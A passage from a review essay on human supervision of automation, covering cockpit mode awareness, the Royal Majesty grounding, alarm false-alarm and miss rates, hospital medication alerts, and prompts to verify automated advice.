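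In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel at the right of the screen showed the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a change. In the other half, aviators saw only the switches. The panel explained why a task was handed over, whereas the Recommender's working concerns whether a particular answer is right.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, based on a combined analysis of ten measures, including self-ratings, pupil size, heart rhythm and task performance. The aviators themselves noticed no reliable difference. Taken individually, only two measures differed reliably between the displays: aviators' scores for multitasking efficiency and for system monitoring. Vogl and colleagues say that the panel made both worse. They also say that aviators without it understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next. They tested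 this by freezing the simulation and asking questions.

The published averages don't match that description. Each figure in the table below is the mean of the two sessions with the same display.

| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
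| System monitoring score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the situation (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction of what comes next (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

By these figures, pilots multitasked, monitored and predicted better when they could see the panel. Only the result for understanding agrees with the conclusion that the panel did harm. A reversed sign or swapped label in the analysis could explain the conflict, but it isn't clear whether the averages or the conclusions are wrong. Until someone settles that, the study is weak evidence that explanations overload people.

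This design could still plausibly have added to the aviators' workload. The panel was one more place to look during four simultaneous tasks, and it let them adjust how the automation made its decisions, which was one more thing to do. In the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the effects of transparency varied with how closely designers had built the explanation into the display people used for their main task. The Recommender's working helps with a decision the student is already making, whereas the Army panel covered something separate from the flying tasks.

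Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such information during demanding phases of flight and making it available on demand. They didn't test this, because their aviators had the panel either for a whole session or not at all. In the vehicle experiments, which come closer to testing it, letting people ask for information made them no more accurate than showing them everything. Hiding the panel also assumes that a busy aviator will remember to ask for it.

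### Difficulty, workload and risk

The students asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, which doesn't fit the simple claim that people ask for information least when they need it most. But a difficult decision is different from a heavy workload, which comes from everything a supervisor has to do at the time. A supervisor may have plenty of time to read during one hard mission with nothing else to attend to, but none when ten easy decisions arrive together. Risk is different from both, since an easy decision can have terrible consequences if it goes wrong.

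Whether an explanation is worth reading depends on the time it takes and the loss it is likely to prevent, and these can favor different choices. In a made-up example, reading an explanation takes 5 seconds, a wrong decision loses 100 points, and the explanation has a 2% chance of preventing one on an easy mission and a 10% chance on a hard one. Reading it then saves an average of 2 points on the easy mission and 10 on the hard one.

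| Value of a second spent on other work | Cost of reading | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | Ask on both |
| 1 | 5 | Ask only on the hard mission |
| 3 | 15 | Ask on neither |

A supervisor who follows this rule asks at least as much on hard missions as on easy ones, but asks less and less as the workload grows. The students' choices are therefore consistent with the idea that workload discourages people from asking, but they aren't evidence for it. A rise in risk can still cancel the effect of a rise in workload if the supervisor takes the added risk seriously, but the students apparently didn't.

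Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to whether the automation has made a mistake. In the first experiment, students rated difficulty before they saw the plan, so their ratings reflected the problem, not the quality of the advice. The Recommender has more chances to make a mistake when the map shows extra conditions, so it makes sense to ask for its reasoning on those missions. But it can also miss the only relevant condition on a mission that looks simple, and a student who asks for its reasoning only when the problem looks hard won't see it for that mission.

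## Evidence from cockpits, control rooms and accidents

When airline pilots supervise the autopilot and automatic throttle of a large jet, one of the things they most often overlook is which modes are active. In one mode, for example, the aircraft follows its planned path down towards the airport, and in another it stays level until someone gives it a new instruction. A few abbreviations on the main flight display show the active modes, but pilots can go a long time without reading them because the same display shows the aircraft's speed, height and heading.

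### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an experiment on how pilots monitor these modes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) had described the plan before the results were available. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using real checklists, while the experimenters recorded their eye movements. The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the experimenters, so participants had no independent colleague to catch their mistakes.

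Three times during the hour, the experimenters made the display show a mode that didn't belong in that part of the flight, without changing how the aircraft flew. They also had the pilots change cruising altitude, which put the autopilot into a mode that would keep the aircraft level past the point where it should have started down, unless the pilot took an extra step.

In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), the pilots spent 2.5% of the time looking at the modes. Their average glance lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display. Even this small share of time allows frequent checks, since 2.5% of an hour is 90 seconds, enough for about 225 glances of that length. Spread evenly, they would come every 16 seconds, often enough to catch most changes soon after they happened.

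The pilots' failure to notice false modes is better evidence of a problem. Each time a false mode appeared, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. In 60 chances to spot one, the pilots looked at least 30 times, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once. The aircraft was still flying correctly, though, so a pilot who checked its height and speed had no cause for alarm.

The change of cruising altitude affected the flight. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots had set the right mode by the time the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and couldn't explain why it hadn't descended.

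Students using AutoCAMS had also looked at readings without taking them in. Some of the pilots may have done the same, but others may have read the mode correctly without knowing what it would make the aircraft do. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight and found gaps in their understanding of the more complex modes. A larger or brighter display wouldn't help a pilot who can read a mode's abbreviation but doesn't know what the mode does.

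Manufacturers try to draw attention to mode changes. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a new mode. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a 2004 report in which Boeing researchers said that pilots still failed to detect 30–40% of the changes. Sarter's review cites a study in which pilots never looked at 40% of them. The two figures may not be independent, since Boeing also took part in the 2007 experiment. Pilots who check a change mostly do so within 10 seconds, and those who haven't looked within 20 seconds tend to miss it. By then the box may have gone, and nothing else shows that the mode is new.

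### Busy crews and quiet ones

The 2007 experiment didn't compare busy pilots with less busy ones. Sarter describes an episode from a 2013 study by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, that fits the idea that workload causes neglect. A crew had abandoned a landing and was climbing away, which is one of the busiest moments in flying. For 22 seconds, the pilot at the controls concentrated on reaching the right altitude while the aircraft strayed sideways. The other pilot, whose job was to monitor, was looking back and forth between the flaps and the airspeed and didn't notice the error either. But we can't tell from one episode how often the same crew would have missed the error with less to do.

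People can also look at their instruments less when they have less work to do. In a 1978 experiment, seven airline pilots flew landing approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator. They looked at the flight director, an instrument that shows how to steer, 52% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 73% when they were flying by hand. Senders and colleagues had predicted something like this for people overseeing an autopilot.

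In another experiment in Sarter's review, researchers secretly made the two pilots' separate airspeed displays in an Airbus A320 disagree by a slowly growing amount. Pilots who spent more time checking their colleague's display, which was optional, discovered the fault sooner. Only six crews took part, and the more alert pilots may have been better at both checking and diagnosing.

How long pilots look at each instrument may not be enough to tell good monitoring from bad. In *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026) had 36 pilots each fly one approach to Seattle in a simulated light aircraft, with cloud hiding the runway until late in the descent. They classed 22 approaches as successful, based on how closely the pilot kept to the right path and speed. Before the final approach, the successful pilots spent 25% of their time looking at the altitude and vertical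 speed instruments, compared with 18% for the others. The successful pilots spent less than 1% of their time looking outside, where there was nothing useful to see, compared with 4% for the others.

On the final approach, the two groups did not reliably differ in how they divided their time among the instruments, but they did seem to look at them in a different order. Unsuccessful pilots were more likely to go from the instrument showing the aircraft's tilt to those for sideslip and heading, perhaps because they were correcting errors they had already made, in which case the order was a result of flying badly rather than a cause. The successful pilots also had far more experience, averaging 1,896 flight hours compared with 440 for the unsuccessful pilots.

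The experiment shows the limits of the EV model as a standard, since two pilots can divide their looking time in nearly the same way and perform very differently. However, these pilots were flying by hand, so it provides no direct evidence of how people check automation.

### Railway signallers and what they understood

Pilots in simulators know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, instead watched experienced railway signallers on ordinary shifts at four UK control centres. Software called Automatic Route Setting chooses each train's route and decides which late train goes first. The signallers monitor it and can overrule it, either by setting a route before the software does or by switching it off for a stretch of track. But the software doesn't show which route it is about to set, so signallers must predict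 it from experience.

Each observation lasted 90 minutes. The researchers recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, such as reading a newspaper. They counted monitoring as active if the signaller was sitting up and passive if sitting back. Signallers also filled in a questionnaire about several components of trust, including the software's reliability, its competence and how well they understood it.

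Signallers behaved differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar, so workload alone is unlikely to explain how much they monitored or intervened. Some trust ratings differed between groups that intervened to different degrees. Understanding was the strongest component of trust, whereas laboratory studies have usually found that reliability and competence matter most. Balfe and colleagues had expected a difference from the laboratory findings, because safety-critical software has to be reliable before a railway will use it.

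Understanding the software could affect how signallers check it, because those who can predict its decisions know both when to step in and when it is safe to look away. Intervening may also improve understanding, since people who intervene often get more chances to learn how the software behaves. Posture is a crude measure of attention, because people can study the screen while sitting back or be distracted while sitting up.

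The study also shows a limit to what careful monitoring can achieve. A signaller who wants to know what the software will do next can't look it up, because the designers didn't provide a panel that shows it.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a loose cable.

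The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable separated about 52 minutes into the voyage. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate didn't allow for the wind and current that were pushing the ship west. The error grew by an average of only about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to feel, but it accumulated over the long voyage.

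The receiver gave two signs of the change. It chirped for a total of one second, like a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The letters were very small, on a screen about 3 inches high, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. But they stayed there for the rest of the voyage, about 33 hours. (The NTSB says that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, which fits its timings only if the count starts when the ship left port.)

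The officers almost certainly looked at that screen, because they took positions from it to plot the ship's course on a chart. They also used those positions to work out the ship's speed, which they recorded every hour from 15:00 on the first day to 22:00 on the second. If they missed no entries, they did this 32 times with the letters on display. All of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier occasions.

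After the grounding, when the crew suspected a fault, they noticed the letters at once. The letters were therefore legible, but too small to attract the attention of someone who only wanted the position.

### Why the alarm stayed silent

The officers expected a fault to be obvious. When the GPS had given bad positions in the past, a loud alarm had usually gone off and the map on the radar screen had jumped about. The NTSB concluded that the officers were relying on this alarm instead of checking the receiver.

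The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of position and sounded the alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away from it. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed it to read that mark. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had left unconnected. The radar map therefore continued to show the ship on course. The positions plotted on the chart came from the same receiver, so they could only agree with the map, even though plotting them looked like an independent check.

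Other information on the bridge could have exposed the error.

| Check | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The ship's true position | The second officer, on watch at the end, used it only as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| Depth readings, shown on the console at the press of a button | Water much shallower than expected | Nobody displayed them, and the depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero |
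| Radar at 12-mile range | Nantucket Island | The second officer had set it to 6 miles |
| Buoys along the shipping lane | That the ship wasn't in the lane | The chief officer mistook another buoy for the first one, and the second officer never saw the next |
| Lookouts | Lights on Nantucket, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports and did nothing |

The depth reading was optional information, available at the press of a button. The NTSB thought it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

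The evidence about Loran-C is less clear. The chief officer said he had compared the Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was roughly steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course by then. The Loran-C was showing the correct position after the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. They concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two systems.

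Heavy workload is a poor explanation for any of this. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the second officer had slept for seven hours and then taken a two-hour nap. If workload mattered, it was probably too light. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also poor training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Attributing the accident to complacency would leave out much of that. It would also suggest that the officers needed to look more often, even though they had been looking at the receiver every hour.

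### The Patriot shootings

People often cite two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq as examples of automation bias. In March, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several contributing causes other than the usual explanation that the soldiers trusted the computer too much. These included the way the system classified missiles, the battery's lack of communication links and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether they were under attack.

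The dispute depends partly on what the crew could have checked. If other information would have identified the Tornado within that minute, and the crew ignored it, automation bias is a reasonable description. If nothing available to them would have revealed the error, checking had little value, however dangerous the decision, and they may have deferred to the computer because they had no better evidence.

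### Safe voyages and hindsight

Accident investigations rarely include uneventful trips. Sarter cites a 1994 review of 24 crashes in which crews flew an aircraft into the ground while it was still under control. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, concluded that in half of them the crew had not monitored properly. To know whether poor monitoring raised the risk, we would also need to know how common it was on safe flights.

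Suppose officers skipped a certain check in nine out of ten groundings. If they also skip it on nine out of ten safe voyages, skipping it makes no difference to the risk. If they skip it on only one safe voyage in ten, the risk of grounding is 81 times as high when they skip it. The accident reports would look the same in both cases.

It is also hard to tell from accidents whether workload is to blame. Mumaw and Billman describe an analysis of 18 aviation accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In every one, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand, sometimes because the pilots had decided to do something else, such as paperwork. This fits the experiments in which competing tasks drew people away from the gauges. But the analysts chose only events in which awareness failed, and pilots also do paperwork on flights that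 end safely.

Hindsight is another problem, because anyone who reads about the *Royal Majesty* already knows that the letters DR mattered. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) instead describes the accident from the crew's point of view, to show how the automation shaped what they thought and did. The evidence looked much less alarming to them. The chief officer had expected a buoy at a certain time, distance and bearing, and the radar showed one there. By coincidence, this was a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles from the one he had in mind. When he handed over the watch, the chart, the map and the radar sighting all seemed to agree.

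Less than two hours before a cruise ship ran aground, a fishing boat radioed it and gave the ship's position, which was 17 miles from where its second officer believed he was. He didn't answer. The NTSB thought this was reasonable, because the call didn't sound urgent and gave him little reason to think it was meant for him.

One way to limit hindsight bias is to judge people by rules that existed before the accident. The company's instructions required officers to call the master, the ship's captain, if they failed to sight a navigation mark when they expected it. The second officer broke this rule when he failed to see the second buoy and didn't call the master. When the master asked about the buoy, the officer said he had seen it. The instructions also required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but they didn't specify a method or require anyone to compare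 the GPS with the Loran-C.

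## Tests of alerts and other remedies

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on an alarm to alert them when they needed to check their position. This would have been sensible if the alarm had worked, because nobody can check everything. Much of the research on remedies is about such alarms, and most of the rest is about ways to make people check without one.

### How a criticality-triggered alert works

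A criticality-triggered alert appears when the estimated harm from an error passes a threshold. It automatically shows the supervisor information for the few decisions where skipping it would be dangerous, and the information panel stays closed for the rest.

Each time the automation proposes an action, the alerting software estimates the chance that the action is wrong and the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. It multiplies the two to get the expected harm, so a 2% chance of losing 500 gives an expected harm of 10. The software shows the hidden information only if the expected harm is above a threshold.

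One way to set the threshold is to alert the supervisor only when a check is worth its time. This is the case when the expected harm is more than r × t / q, the value of the time the check takes divided by the chance that it exposes the error. Suppose again that a check takes 10 seconds and exposes 60% of errors. In a quiet period, when a second is worth 0.2, the threshold is 3.3. In a busy period, when a second is worth 1, it is 16.7. An action with an expected harm of 10 should therefore trigger an alert only in the quiet period, while an action with an expected harm of 100 should trigger one in both. The software therefore also has to estimate how busy the supervisor is.

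The designer then has to choose what the alert shows. In the vehicle task, it could open the whole panel or list the conditions on the map beside those the Recommender had counted. The list would be quicker to read and make the missing rain harder to overlook. The designer must also choose how forcefully to interrupt. A coloured mark lets the supervisor carry on with other work, a sound draws them away from it, and a box over the approve button prevents them from approving until they respond.

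The chance of error is usually the hardest part to estimate. When the Recommender leaves out the rain, nothing in its own calculation looks wrong. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* had the same problem because it compared two positions that came from the same faulty data. The loss from an error is often easier to judge, since a designer can list in advance which drugs are most toxic or which manoeuvres a crew can't undo. An alert based mainly on the loss can work even when the automation gives no sign of a mistake, but it will also go off for many correct actions.

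### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions are critical, and that the alert catches 90% of them but also goes off for 5% of the other 990. The supervisor gets 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of the alerts are true. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, about 48% would be true.

| In every 1,000 actions | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
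|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 48% |
| Critical actions with no alert | 1 | 1 |

Even the 15% alert could save a lot of work. If each alert leads to a 10-second check, the supervisor covers nine of the ten critical actions in about 10 minutes. Checking all 1,000 actions would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

Raising an alert's threshold lowers its false-alarm rate but also makes it miss more critical actions. In the usual signal detection model, the alert with the 5% false-alarm rate has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9. Raising its threshold until the false-alarm rate is 1% would reduce the share of critical actions it catches from 90% to about 73%. To keep catching 90% at the 1% rate, the alert would have to be better at distinguishing critical actions from ordinary ones, with a d′ of about 3.6.

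One in ten critical actions comes without an alert. Only about one in 940 of the actions without an alert is critical, so a busy supervisor has good reason not to check them. A better alert makes the supervisor even less likely to open the panel for a critical action it misses.

A true alert also doesn't mean that the automation has made a mistake. If the automation is wrong on 2% of critical actions, the nine true alerts include an average of 0.18 errors. With the 5% false-alarm rate, the supervisor would encounter a dangerous error about once in 325 alerts. Nearly every check would therefore seem like a waste of time, even if the alert were working as intended.

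### False alarms, misses and busy pilots

In 2001, Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance is how readily they respond when it sounds, and reliance is how much they leave the underlying information unchecked while it is silent. (Chen and colleagues use the same two words differently.) In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested how alarm errors affect people under high workload. Their two experiments had 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, who flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft and searched for targets while an alarm helped them watch for system failures. People who got more false alarms did worse at handling the failures. People whose alarms missed more failures did worse at their other tasks, probably because they couldn't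 rely on a silent alarm and had to keep watching the gauges themselves.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker in an experiment with 39 student pilots, divided into four groups. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of these alarms erred mostly by giving false alarms, and the other mostly by missing failures. Some failures happened during ordinary flight, and others while the pilot was busy inspecting a target through a camera.

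| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught in ordinary flight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures caught while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond while inspecting a target | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of ordinary flight spent looking at gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

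In ordinary flight, the pilots caught every failure, however bad the alarm was. When they were busy, pilots who got frequent false alarms caught less than half as many failures as those with no alarm. After an alarm, the false-alarm group took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots whose alarm was perfect or mostly missed failures. The false-alarm group then took about 7 more seconds to respond, and Wickens and colleagues think they spent that time checking whether the alarm was true.

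The pilots whose alarm missed failures responded quickly when it did sound. But in ordinary flight they looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did, so the alarm left them less attention for other tasks.

These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot. Pilots with no alarm took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to respond, so the two averages can't cover the same failures. Still, the experiment is one of the few to test alerts at two levels of load, and unreliable alarms reduced detection only at the higher level.

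False alarms can also make people distrust an alarm when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. For one group, the alarm never missed a failure but went off on 32 of the 40 trials without one. These students didn't need to look at the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked worse during silent periods than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were looking anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage overall than missed failures. However, the alarm was false far more often than most designers would accept, and the experiment didn't vary the workload.

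People respond to alarms much more often when more of the alarms are true. In one experiment where alarms were true half the time, only 8% of participants responded to nearly all of them, and most of the rest responded to about half. When 90% of alarms were true, 90% of participants responded to nearly all. When fewer than about 40% were true, many more people ignored almost every alarm.

By that standard, the 15% alert would work poorly. A supervisor who responded to 15% of its alerts at random would check only one or two of the nine true ones. With the 48% alert, a supervisor who responded to 48% would check about four. But people don't always match their response rate to an alert's reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings once the experimenters introduced false alarms, whether the reliability was high or low.

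### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have long used alerts that people can dismiss. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs and medical record and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and cites override rates of 58% to 95% in early studies and 91% to 96% in recent ones. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

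Some systems have lower override rates. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors in Saudi Arabia overrode 22% to 29% of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit.

An override can also be the right decision. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had a record of earlier treatment with such a drug and only 4% when there was none. They seem to have considered patients' histories and judged that those who had taken the drug before could take it again, though the figures don't show whether they were right.

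Emergency doctors overrode 3 of 75 painkiller warnings (4%), compared with 52% in family and internal medicine. They also had the lowest override rate in the Saudi data, although the differences were small. These results show that a high-pressure setting can have a low override rate, but they are weak evidence about the effect of workload, because emergency departments aren't always busy and their doctors may see fewer patients with a record of taking the drug.

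Researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they get too many alerts. Ray and Wilson (2026) found that the criteria for identifying it are poorly defined. Override rates also don't measure what happens to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

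Giving doctors fewer alerts can improve what they prescribe. In a randomised trial, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands tested software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk for their patients. Doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, according to *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*. Five of the units already had interaction alerts, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts in the other four.

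Hospitals can also vary the response with the seriousness of the warning, an approach similar to a criticality-triggered alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions at three levels.

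| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The differences between levels are very large, but the hospital didn't assign the levels at random, so some of the gap could reflect the type of problem. It stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. Requiring a reason also did little to stop doctors who chose to give one, since 97% of prescriptions with a written reason went through.

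An alert can miss a lot without anyone noticing. From January to March, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of a children's nasal spray. Pharmacists revised the alert's rule in April, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been prescribing the same doses before the change without triggering an alert.

Some hospitals show certain warnings only when doctors press a check button, to avoid interrupting them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* suggests that this may reduce excessive alerts, but doctors who press the button still see many that don't matter for their patient. The button also makes the warnings optional again, so doctors may ignore fewer of the warnings they see but leave more unopened.

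Doctors can see a medication alert without opening a panel, and an alert that appears in front of the order is hard to miss. But the doctor may still not take in the warning. None of these hospital studies measured how busy the doctor was when an alert appeared.

### Alarms that show how certain they are

If most alerts are false, one remedy is to show people which ones are more likely to be true. In one experiment, 60 people running a simulated chemical plant calculated orders for supplies while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. Some participants had an alarm with only a green light and a red one. Others got the same number of alerts, but the system divided them into 16 red alarms, 14 of which were true, and 52 amber warnings, which were much less likely to be true.

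When people had no way to check the plain alarms, they responded to about two-thirds of them. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings. They made fewer wrong decisions about containers and completed more orders.

Other participants could click a button to see whether the container was faulty. Those with the plain alarm checked 92% of its alerts, while those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. Both groups made far fewer mistakes than people who couldn't check, and the graded alarm left more time for orders.

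These people were doing two jobs at once, yet they opened the optional information about nine times in ten when an alert was uncertain. The check was quick and completely settled the question, and they could tell from the alert when it was worth checking. This result is encouraging for criticality-triggered alerts, although checking a real panel will seldom settle the question so clearly.

Finer grading isn't necessarily better. In another experiment with the same simulation, 59 people each used one of four alarm systems and had no way to check.

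| System | Share of alerts that were true | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, low threshold | 43% | Responded to some alarms |
| One alarm, high threshold | 69% | Responded to every alarm |
| Alarm and one kind of warning | 88% for alarms, 29% for warnings | Responded to nearly all alarms and some warnings |
| Alarm and two kinds of warning | 88% for alarms, 50% and 18% for warnings | Responded to nearly all alarms, many of the likelier warnings and few of the others |

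People with the single high-threshold alarm missed the fewest faults, even though that alarm detected fewer faults than the others. Based on the settings, it would have detected about 22 of every 30 faults, and the low-threshold alarm about 29. But a person who responded to a random 43% of the low-threshold alarms would repair only 12 of those 29 faults. People responded to the high-threshold alarm every time, so they repaired all 22.

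This result depends on the alarm being people's only evidence. If they can check each alert with little effort, the low threshold looks much better. Faults were also common in the simulation, affecting 30% of containers. When only 1% of actions are critical, most alerts may still be false after the threshold is raised, as in the example of 1,000 actions.

Other attempts to grade alerts or advice by certainty have failed. In a dissertation on air traffic conflict alerts, Colcombe found that showing the likelihood of a conflict didn't make up for the harm that a low alert threshold did to people's other work. In the vehicle task, confidence labels on the Recommender's advice did not improve overall accuracy.

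Showing supervisors how certain the automation is can help with all three failures, by indicating which panel to open, when to look and when to read carefully. The evidence conflicts on whether this helps only under high workload. An early experiment with just four participants found a benefit only when workload was high, but a later one also found a benefit when it was low.

### Prompts to verify and a second crew member

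A designer can ask people to check every output instead of estimating which ones need checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested this for NASA in the 1990s, using a flight simulation much like MATB-II. Students tracked a moving circle with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated aid signaled when to act, but it was sometimes wrong.

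Skitka's final report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, begins with an experiment on whether the aid makes people less watchful. Eighty students, half of them with the aid, dealt with 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. All the students knew that the gauges were always right and could see them without clicking.

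The aid still prevented more errors than it caused. Students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The next experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. The experimenters also varied the training. They told some students that they could verify the instructions and others that they must. They told the rest that they must, and also taught them how people come to rely too much on automation and what errors result.

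| Training | False instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors to students helped, but those students still followed more than two in five of the false instructions. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events they missed. The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error, which isn't surprising, because it appeared every time and so didn't indicate which instructions were wrong. A criticality-triggered alert at least singles out some decisions.

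Adding a second crew member made no difference either. In each pair of students, one flew while the other helped to monitor and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for monitoring, but either could have left it to the other. The co-pilot was busy, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a second person whose only task is monitoring. A companion experiment found the same kinds of error among pairs of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

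An independent reviewer can stop some errors, but only if they have enough time. The Shanghai hospital also used online pharmacists as reviewers. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, a pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the system let it through. Of the 1,384 prescriptions that reached a pharmacist, 295 (21%) timed out. Pharmacists disapproved of 220, and doctors accepted 160 of those judgements and rejected the other 60.

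Making people answerable for their decisions had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been present, much as some AutoCAMS students did.

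Prompts and instructions to verify are mainly meant to make people look, while a second crew member should also help when the first looks but doesn't take in the information. The student experiments had people do several tasks at once but kept the workload constant, so they can't show whether workload changes how well any of these remedies works. Training in which the aid fails has had better results, although the AutoCAMS experiments didn't vary the workload either.

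### Louder signals and easier checks

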